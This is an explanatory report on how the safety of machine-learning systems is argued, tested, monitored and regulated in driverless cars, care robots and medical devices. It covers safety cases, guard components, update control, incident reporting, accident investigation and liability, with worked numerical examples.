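In the second row, the software judges the resident's situation correctly but the robot still does the wrong thing. Waymo's cars failed in the same way with stopped school buses. SACE therefore defines a hazardous scenario by the task, the surroundings and the robot's decision, and treats a mistaken conclusion as one possible cause. Doing nothing also counts as a decision. An automatic insulin pump that correctly detects a rise in blood sugar but keeps the same dose can seriously harm a patient.

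Neither guide specifies an acceptable rate of injury. The AMLAS guide suggests comparing the new system with an existing one, consulting standards, and asking experts and users. For the steadying robot, the natural comparison is how often residents fall while a care worker is holding them. Developers usually choose a level of risk that other people will bear, and those people may not accept the comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby report a common view that driverless cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. Waiting for a car that is 1,000 times safer would also lead to deaths, because people would go on driving in the meantime.

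### Turning a requirement into numbers

Developers have to turn an aim such as "recognise stop signs safely" into measurable requirements before they can train a network to meet it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through this example with AMLAS. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the software has to detect it in the correct place in 95% of video frames. The chance of reporting a sign that isn't there has to be below 1% in each frame, and the reported position has to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

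At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate would produce a false stop sign detection about every three seconds. A 1% requirement is reasonable only if another part of the car waits until the system detects the sign in several frames before it brakes. That works if errors in successive frames are mostly unrelated, but a branch that hides half a sign will hide it in many frames in a row.

The developers then translate the requirements into a score that their tools can calculate. The example uses mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and errors of position, and must be at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues want proof that a model with this score also meets the three original requirements. This is sensible, since a model might make up for missing some signs by locating the others very accurately.

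AMLAS sets four tests for the data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Pictures from Germany, for example, include signs that a British car will never encounter, so the developers have to remove them. The AMLAS guide also describes a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure with excellent reported results, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men.

Completeness can be very expensive. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes

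4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Some of these can't occur, but 100 pictures of each would come to 172,800 for a single type of sign. In the example, the developers have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones. This helps only if a network that works on artificial rain also works on real rain.

After development, the model needs a final test on data that were not used to develop it. These data should overrepresent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign on a foggy evening. Mathematical proofs can sometimes supplement the tests by showing that small changes to an image will not change the model's answer, but proof methods can't yet handle networks as large as those many companies use.

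*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the AMLAS process produces. Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence beneath each of those. The diagram also shows the assumptions. AMLAS has a very large one, which is that whoever analysed the whole vehicle gave the learned component the right requirements. A perfect detector of school buses would have passed every stage of AMLAS, even if the car's planning software then drove past the bus.

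AMLAS is mainly for networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and reward. Paterson and colleagues do not intend AMLAS for large language models, so the maker of a robot that takes orders in plain language would need other methods. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a maker can at least list the hazards of a machine with one job, whereas the hazards of a general model depend on everything people might ask it to do.

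### What UL 4600 adds

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the standard UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It includes long lists of topics to consider, and design teams are expected to add their own. A traditional product standard might instead set a limit, such as the highest temperature the outside of a kettle may reach. Underwriters Laboratories, the American standards body behind UL 4600, quotes Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, as saying that the standard's approach leaves room for fast-changing technology.

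The lists are useful because a team that has never thought about damaged sensors, for example, can't argue that it has dealt with them. But a company can conform to UL 4600 and still have an unsafe car. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". It also leaves out the risks of relying on a human driver to supervise the vehicle. Uber's test car relied on one, so its safety case would have needed a separate argument that the driver would keep watching the road.

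### When two safeguards fail together

The steadying robot shows how an argument can fail even if every measurement in it is correct. In this invented example, the maker has 1,000 robots that each steady someone ten times a day, or 3.65 million manoeuvres a year. The person is unsteady in one manoeuvre out of 100. The vision model misses one in 1,000 of these cases, and the force monitor, which measures how hard the person is pulling on the robot's arm, misses one in 1,000 of the cases the vision model missed. To be cautious, the maker assumes that every case both parts miss ends in a serious injury.

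3,650,000 × 1/100 = 36,500 cases of unsteadiness a year

36,500 × 1/1,000 = 36.5 that the vision model misses

36.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0365 that the force monitor misses too

This is about 0.04 injuries a year, or one every 27 years. It easily meets the target of at most one a year.

The last line assumes that the monitor is as good in the cases the vision model misses as it is in all the others. But a thick dressing gown can hide a resident's posture from the camera and also soften her pull on the arm. A loose bracket might shake both sensors. If the monitor fails in a tenth of the cases that the vision model misses, the result is

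36.5 × 1/10 = 3.65 injuries a year.

That is nearly four times the target and 100 times the first estimate, although neither part has become worse. The monitor can still miss only one in 1,000 cases of unsteadiness overall, or 36.5 a year. The higher figure requires only that the vision model also miss 3.65 of those cases. Both parts would pass their separate tests, and the two test reports would not be enough to tell whether to expect 0.04 injuries a year or 3.7.

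The maker therefore needs to know how often the monitor fails *when the vision model has already failed*. To meet the target, that rate must be at most 1 in 36.5, or 2.7%. To show this, the maker would have to see the monitor catch about 110 of the vision model's misses in a row. The calculation is the same one that gives the miles needed to prove a car safe. The fleet would take three years to produce that many misses and might injure 11 people in that time. The maker would do better to stage them before release, with volunteers in harnesses, in the dark, in steam and in thick clothing, though these tests would cover only the causes that someone had thought of.

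Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply failure rates. They accept that a system with several different components is generally more reliable than one with a single component, but say no practical test can show that the components fail independently. Some situations are difficult for every kind of sensor. In the example, even the disappointing monitor prevents nine out of ten of the injuries that the vision model would have failed to prevent. The maker should keep the monitor, but should not claim that it prevents 999 out of 1,000.

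A second safeguard can also cause injuries. If the monitor wrongly reacts in one in 1,000 manoeuvres in which the person is steady, the robots will suddenly grip someone about 3,600 times a year. If one in 1,000 of these grips pulls the person over and injures her seriously, that adds 3.6 serious injuries a year.

### Relying less on the learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust learned software as little as possible. They recommend a *guard*, a simpler component that checks what the learned software proposes and overrides it if necessary. Engineers can build a guard by conventional methods and understand it almost completely, so the safety case can rely on the guard even if nobody fully understands the rest. This works well for a drone that has to stay within a set area. An ordinary navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave and turn it back, whatever the neural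 network proposes.

A guard is much harder to build for a driverless car, because it must detect other people, and learned software does that best. A guard that uses the car's own list of nearby objects can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list. One with its own simple sensors can, but its reactions are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against cars crossing at a junction. A car that braked hard for every unidentified object would also be unpleasant to ride in, and other drivers would run into the back of it.

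Their solution is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the station, a second system brings it back if it drifts out of its normal range, and a third shuts it down. In a car, the main learned software would drive, and a second learned system, with different training, would intervene early when a manoeuvre looked risky. A simple emergency brake would be the last resort. The safety case depends on the brake. The second learned system only has to make hard braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate, which takes far less evidence to show than that it prevents deaths.

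The weak point is still the brake, which has to recognise every kind of emergency for the argument to work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead might suit a fast road. The car would then need a very reliable way to choose between the guards.

Sometimes a maker can change the job so that a simple guard is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention giving an automated shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't share the road. A care home could attach a resident to a harness on a ceiling rail. The harness would catch her even if the robot's camera and force monitor both failed, but she could walk only where there was a rail, and someone would have to put the harness on her each time.

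A guard isn't always possible. No simple program can check whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, so the maker of a diagnostic model has to justify confidence in the model itself, which is the aim of AMLAS, or depend on a radiologist. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that many systems need both a guard and justified confidence in the model.

### Recognising the limits and stopping safely

Restricting the operational design domain makes every other step easier because it leaves fewer situations to analyse and test. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) points out that it also makes the product less useful. A steadying robot that works only on dry floors can't help residents in a wet bathroom, where many of them need it most.

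The system also has to detect when it is nearing the edge of its domain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that is safe only up to a certain intensity of rain. It cannot measure this exactly, so it uses the sensor that switches the windscreen wipers to their fastest setting, which happens before the rain reaches the limit. The problem is harder for an agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow, because rain can turn gradually to sleet and then to snow. If the limit is too sharp, a machine may switch rapidly between classifying itself as inside the domain and outside it. One remedy is to keep it in the cautious state for a minimum time.

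Some limits are difficult to write down in advance, so software can also compare each new input with its training data and give a warning if the input looks unfamiliar. This might catch a walking frame of a design that was missing from the robot's training data. It will not catch every error, because a model can be wrong about things that look familiar. Bloomfield and Rushby describe small stickers that make software misread a road sign, and changes to a picture that people can't see. They also suggest using failed predictions as a warning. If a car ahead suddenly disappears from view, the software can register that something may be hiding it, and slow down.

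A system with low confidence in its answer can *abstain*, declining to act or to give a result. Abstaining does little harm if someone else is available to do the job, but otherwise it may only shift the risk elsewhere. If the steadying robots abstain from 2% of manoeuvres, they will withhold help 73,000 times a year, or about once every five days for each robot. A resident who gets tired of waiting may stand up alone and fall, and the safety case has to include that fall even though the robot was not near her.

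Abstaining in the middle of a manoeuvre requires a safe fallback. SACE requires the maker to work out the least dangerous response for each way the system might leave its domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car in a storm can't change the weather. Handing control to a person is often a poor fallback. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, and at 60 mph the car would travel more than 900 metres in that time.

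The fallback also has to survive the fault that triggers it. A robot that lowers a resident gently into a chair when its main battery fails needs a second battery. If both batteries depend on the same fuse, a blown fuse will cut off both, and the robot won't be able to lower the resident.

### What each sector demands before release

The three sectors ask for different kinds of evidence.

| Sector | Main standards or rules | What the maker has to show | What can still be missing |
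|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | An analysis of hazards, tests, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Evidence of injuries in real use |
| Personal care robots | ISO 13482 (2014 edition) | An assessment of physical hazards, reduced by design, protective devices and warnings | Detailed tests for learned software |
| Medical devices | Clinical evaluation in Europe; clearance or approval in the United States | Data on safety and performance, sometimes from a similar device | Proof that patients end up healthier |

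ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in road vehicles and, as Burton and colleagues note, requires a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, such as a car that drives past a school bus because of how its software ranks dangers. In 2019 Burton and colleagues found that this approach still focused on driver assistance, but the 2022 edition also covers fully driverless cars.

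ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about AI in road vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), written while the standard was still in development, reports that the standard's scope stressed the importance of arguing for safety in this way. American federal law does not require driverless taxis to meet any of these standards, and leaves manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

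ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch things for people, help them to move, or carry them. Its 2014 edition is older than most of the learned software in today's care robots. The standard does not apply to medical devices, so the same robotic arm for steadying people could fall under different rules depending on what its maker says it is for. A maker that sells the arm to help people walk to the dining room mainly has to show that it won't crush or drop anyone, but if the maker claims that it treats a walking disorder, the arm may count as a medical device and need clinical evidence as well.

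Medical rules come closest to requiring evidence that a product works on real people, but a "clinical evaluation" does not always involve a new trial. In Europe a maker may be able to use data from an equivalent device, and in the United States many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Few makers have to run a trial like the Swedish breast-screening trial.

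Each sector could borrow safety methods from the others. A hospital buying a sepsis model would benefit from the kind of hazard analysis that carmakers do, which might have revealed that doctors' antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs. A care home would benefit from a clinical trial of a lifting robot. Such borrowing has already happened with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration asks their makers to submit a safety case for approval.

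### Weaknesses of safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the product. Because they set out to show that it is safe, they find supporting evidence more easily than evidence against. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the method. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those responsible had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe.

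To remedy this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose having people argue against the case as seriously as others have argued for it. For the steadying robot, one engineer might spend a month trying to find clothes, furniture and lighting that defeat both sensors at once. This only works if the critic is free to delay the release, and a consultant who depends on the company for next year's contract may be reluctant to find many problems.

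A safety case can also rest on assumptions that nobody has tested. Waymo's remote help at dark junctions, for example, worked only as long as not too many cars requested it at once. Every safety decision involves assumptions, and writing them down at least lets a reviewer find them. But a reader can mistake a written assumption for a test result. Makers should have to say how they tested each assumption and how they would notice after release if it stopped being true.

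Long arguments are also weaker than they look. Suppose that a safety case depends on ten assumptions, and that its authors are 95% sure of each. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%.

Safety cases have traditionally expressed this kind of uncertainty poorly. SACE marks the places in the diagram where readers need a further argument for confidence, for example that the list of hazards is complete. This is an improvement, but it adds text and still doesn't quantify the uncertainty. A harness that catches the resident whatever else goes wrong would strengthen the argument more than another 50 pages, because most of the ten assumptions would no longer matter.

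There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Paterson and colleagues describe the history of their use in aerospace, railways, defence and nuclear power as a success. That history shows that regulators and engineers find safety cases useful. But these industries also have strict rules, trained operators and independent accident investigators, so it is hard to say how much of their safety comes from the safety cases.

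Researchers could test whether writing a safety case helps engineers find more flaws. They could give 40 teams of engineers a care robot design with 20 hidden flaws, ask half the teams to write a safety case and the other half to review the design in their usual way, and count how many flaws each team found in the same number of hours.

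## Keeping a system safe after release

A safety case covers one version of a system in one setting, and the maker may replace that version within weeks. Most updates improve a system, but one that changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions made them drive past stopped school buses. Tests of the earlier version could not justify confidence in the updated one.

The setting can also change while the software stays the same. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules for driverless vehicles, therefore describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the system's life.

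### Checking an update

*Change control* is the procedure for deciding whether to release an update. Suppose the maker of a walking robot for care homes has a new vision model that recognises walking frames better. The team first runs the model on recordings of every past incident and near miss to check that old faults have not come back. This test takes little effort, but it covers only the faults the maker already knows about.

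To look for new faults, the team lists everything else in the robot that uses the model's output. For example, the software that decides how firmly to hold a resident may use the model's confidence. If the new model is generally more confident than the old one, the grip may change even when every answer is correct. With a list like this, Waymo's engineers might have traced the connection between the August release's new prediction method and the rule about not blocking buses.

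The new model can then run silently on robots already in use while the old one stays in control. Engineers examine where the two disagree. This puts no resident at risk and uses the whole fleet, but it shows only where the models first disagree, because the old model decides what the robot does next.

In a *staged release*, the maker gives the update to a few machines before the rest. This limits the damage if something is wrong, but rare faults take longer to show up in a small group. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day, and an update makes the cars wrongly pass one in 1,000. If the company updated 1% of the cars, it would wait 100 school days on average for the first violation, compared with about one day if it updated them all. The first group will reveal more faults if it operates where the hazards are, for instance on school routes with a safety driver in each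 car.

The company should decide before release what would make it withdraw the update, because afterwards it will have reasons to wait. The update may have fixed other problems, and a single bad event could be chance. The company also needs an earlier version to go back to. If the update closed a security hole, going back reopens it, so it may be safer to keep the update and restrict where the machines work. A care robot should not switch versions while it is holding someone.

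### Testing whether a repair worked

Further incidents followed both Waymo's school bus repair and its freeway repair, so companies and regulators need a way to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose, with invented rates, that a company's cars wrongly pass one stopped school bus in 1,000, and that the company says a repair has cut this tenfold, to one in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula used earlier for deaths, 95% confidence in that claim takes

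3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 encounters without a violation.

A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day would need 30 school days. But a repair that does exactly what the company says would nearly always fail the test:

| True rate after the repair | Violations expected in 30,000 encounters | Chance of no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no improvement) | 30 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 (as claimed) | 3 | 5% |
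| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

The repaired system's actual violation rate has to be much lower than the rate the company claims before the company can expect a test with no violations. The company could allow a few violations and test for longer, but with three violations it would need about 78,000 encounters to support the same claim.

Finding out that a repair has failed takes much less time than confirming that it worked. The company could set a rule to take its cars off school routes if they commit two violations in the first 3,000 encounters, which this fleet would reach in three days. The rule would have about an 80% chance of catching a repair that changed nothing, and about a 4% chance of wrongly rejecting one that achieved the tenfold cut.

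These figures assume that encounters are independent and that someone counts them all. A car that doesn't recognise a school bus won't log an encounter with one, so the worst failures may be missing from the company's own data. Cameras on the buses avoid this problem, and a school district could use them to run the test without the company's help.

Staged tests are faster. A company can park a school bus on a test track and have the car approach it 300 times in a few days. If the car stops every time, its failure rate on that track is probably below one in 100. This is a good way to discover that a repair doesn't work at all, or that the car can't detect the stop arm in low sun, but 300 runs are far too few to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

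A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but if they are all variations on 50 recorded scenes, the company learns a lot about those scenes and little about others. The other drivers in a recording also behave as they did on the day. If the new software waits where the old software drove on, the simulated van behind will hit the car unless someone has modelled how its driver would have reacted. Simulation is most useful for comparing two versions of the software on a known type of failure. The company can learn only from driving on real roads how often that type occurs and which types nobody thought to simulate.

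### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

If a maker of medical software needs permission for every significant update, a known weakness may stay uncorrected for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to avoid this with *predetermined change control plans*. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. After that, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new application for each (Ballard Spahr, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*).

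The maker of a mammogram model, for example, might plan to retrain it every year on images from new types of machine. The plan could require each version to find at least 90% of the cancers in a test set and to do no worse than its predecessor on any machine already in use. A version that did not meet both requirements would not be released. A version that also predicted a woman's risk of future cancer would be outside the plan and need its own application.

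The FDA reviews the tests once and then depends on the maker to carry them out honestly. A fixed test set also becomes less useful with time. After ten yearly versions, the developers have chosen a model ten times for doing well on the same images, and its scores on those images may have improved more than its ability to find cancer. Adding new cases to the test set each year would help.

The plans are still stricter than the federal rules for American driverless taxis, whose makers don't need approval before releasing driving software or updates. An FDA-style plan for Waymo's August release would have required someone to assess what the new predictions might affect, though they might still not have thought of school buses.

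### What incident reports leave out

Makers see their own monitoring data, but regulators and the public mostly depend on what the law requires makers to report.

| System | What the maker must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles, United States | Crashes involving a death, hospital treatment, an airbag, a tow-away, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days |
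| | Most other crashes that damage property | 15th of the following month |
| Medical devices, United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | Usually 30 days |
| Medical devices, Great Britain | Serious incidents | At most 15 days |
| Care robots that are not medical devices | No dedicated system; general product safety law applies | Varies |

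The vehicle rules come from the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the current version, which applies to 106 named companies, and says the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company does not have to report under this order that its car drove past a stopped school bus or between the cones of a closed lane if the car hit nothing.

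This year NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses, citing the burden on companies. It also declined to collect mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Investigators can ask for mileage later. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it doesn't help anyone trying to compare companies.

The order produces poorer data on driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a maker whose cars transmit little data may never hear about a crash unless the owner mentions it. It may therefore report fewer crashes than a competitor with better monitoring, even if its cars are more dangerous.

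Since June 2025 companies have also been able to leave some minor crashes out of their reports. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, objected in a draft comment that this could hide cases in which an automated car failed to detect an approaching vehicle and get out of its way. NHTSA answers that companies must still report low-cost collisions in which their car struck something or was the only vehicle involved, and that the change mostly removes crashes in which someone else hit a stationary car. The association still has a point, because the change could hide cases in which a car brakes for no reason and is lightly hit from behind.

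California collects more data, and companies there must now report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become immobilised, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These reports replace those of every "disengagement", in which a test driver took over from the software. The old reports included precautionary takeovers, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless ones. The new figures would still leave out a car that illegally passed a stopped school bus without braking hard or having a system failure.

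Medical device reporting works well when staff can see that something went wrong, as when a pump delivers too much of a drug. It works badly for a sepsis model, because a missed alert leaves no visible malfunction to report. Under American law, device reporting duties also do not apply to some software that advises clinicians, provided that the clinicians can check the basis of the advice themselves.

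A care robot sold as a medical device falls under the medical rules. For other care robots, the reporting rules are incomplete. In the European Union, makers of consumer products have had to notify the authorities of serious accidents since December 2024. In England, a care home must tell the Care Quality Commission when a resident is seriously injured, but the commission regulates care homes, not robots, and the maker may never learn that its robot was holding the resident at the time. A useful register would record the robot's model and software version, what it was doing, and how many hours such robots had operated.

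### Finding out why a robot failed

A report that someone was hurt doesn't explain why it happened. In the British Academy statement that Robohub printed, Winfield called for a driverless-car equivalent of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with an accident investigation branch. He argued that people trust airliners because the industry is highly regulated and investigates its accidents openly. An independent investigator also has less reason than a manufacturer to settle for the first convenient explanation, and less reason than the police to look for someone to charge.

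The United States already has such a body for its roads, the NTSB, though it can only recommend changes. It investigated the fatal Uber crash and is investigating Waymo's school bus incidents. It could reconstruct the Uber crash in detail because the car had logged what its software was doing. Without that log, investigators might have found no cause beyond the driver's phone use.

According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield and his colleagues want the law to require something similar in all robots and some AI systems. The device would record the system's internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data, each with the time. They call it an *ethical black box*, after aircraft flight recorders. By May 2022 they had tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and drafted an open standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard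 for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

A log can show that a robot classed a falling resident as steady. If a neural network made that judgement, the log may not show why, but investigators could replay the same sensor data through the network and vary them to see what changes the answer. The log also has to survive the accident, and someone other than the maker must be able to read it. Continuous recording in a home reduces privacy. A log of joint positions and decisions reveals less than video of someone bathing, but it gives investigators less evidence.

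Winfield (2022) was puzzled that there had been almost no research on how to investigate robot accidents. RoboTIPS, his project with researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, therefore staged accidents in which volunteers acted alongside real robots, and had other volunteers investigate them. In the 2022 pilot, which involved a robot that helps an elderly person live independently, the investigators correctly identified the robot's role in the accident.

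*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Salvini and Jirotka, 2024) describes a later simulated accident, in which a volunteer wore a powered upper-body frame. The investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data. They had to explain what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

These exercises are good evidence that the procedure is practical, but weaker evidence that it would find the cause of a real accident, since the researchers had written the scenarios and no company's lawyers were involved. To measure what the recorder adds, researchers could let one team question only the witnesses, let another question the witnesses and read the log, and compare the teams' conclusions over a dozen accidents.

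Winfield also led the drafting of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It is based on the principle that people should always be able to find out why a robot or AI made a particular decision. The standard sets out levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other experts in a dispute. A robot at one of the lower levels for users might come with good documentation, while one at a higher level could explain on request what it had just done. A hospital could specify a level in its contract with a maker. However, the standard is voluntary, and a system's explanation of its own decision may be wrong.

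Rules for driverless cars come closest to making the black box for robots a legal requirement. Rules the California DMV adopted this year require makers to certify that their driverless cars record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and to keep the data for three years. These records help explain crashes, but a recorder that saves data only after a collision would keep nothing about a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

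### What regulators can do in December 2026

California's DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A regulator whose only real sanction is to withdraw a permit may hesitate to use it, because doing so would also end the journeys that go well. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving applied only where the cars had been failing. Waymo told CBS News that it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

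Since 1 July, Californian police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Inside Global Tech reports that the company then has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The maker of a privately owned car must not let its automated system run on public roads until the latest validated updates are installed. This rule gets repairs to cars quickly, but it would spread a faulty update just as fast.

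Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is only partly in force. The part that governs permits for automated taxi and bus services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects the full regime, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles, in the second half of 2027. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than that of the average driver. The government began consulting on a draft of these principles in June, according to Lightwood's (2026) statement to Parliament, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

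The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. This is close to the branch Winfield asked for in 2017. How it will work is less settled, since GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* lists incident investigation among the subjects the government was still seeking views on.

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

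The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply sooner, from 20 January 2027, and matters more for many care robots. It requires machines to keep, for a year, data about the safety decisions their software makes, which is a modest version of the ethical black box. An outside body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The wording is unclear about whether this includes a model that stops learning before release.

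Medical AI in the United States remains under the FDA's ordinary device rules, and change control plans are optional. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring products in use. They must have a plan for collecting evidence about each device and act on what they find. For a diagnostic model, that could mean comparing its scores with patients' outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's first sepsis model, instead of waiting for complaints.

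### Who pays when no person decided

If a taxi driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver or the driver's employer. If a driverless taxi hits the cyclist, there may be no careless person to sue, because the engineers may have followed good practice and the operator may have installed every update. Burton and colleagues use the term *liability gap* for the risk that injured people then bear the loss themselves.

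One proposed remedy is "tech neutrality", the idea that the law should not reward an organisation for choosing a machine over a person, or the reverse. If a hospital had to compensate patients for a nurse's mistakes but not for a model's, it could save money by replacing the nurse with a model, even if the model did the job worse.

British law largely settles who is responsible for what a car does while driving itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim of an accident that an insured automated car causes while driving itself, and can then claim against the maker or anyone else at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Both provisions will begin to matter when the government authorises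 such cars.

In the United States, victims mostly rely on state laws about negligence and defective products. A company that develops, owns and operates its taxis can hardly blame a driver. Liability is harder to settle when one company made the car, another wrote the software and a third ran the service.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a maker can be liable for a defect it introduces in an update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This would help a resident injured by a care robot, because the maker usually holds the robot's log.

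In medicine, a clinician normally makes the final decision, and the patient can claim against the clinician or the hospital. Makers encourage this by stating that a professional must check every result. Liability is less clear if a hospital lets a model clear scans as normal without a radiologist seeing them. The hospital chose to rely on the model, so a patient would probably claim against it first, and it might then try to recover the money from the maker. Before using a model this way, the hospital should agree with the maker in writing who would pay and who keeps the records.
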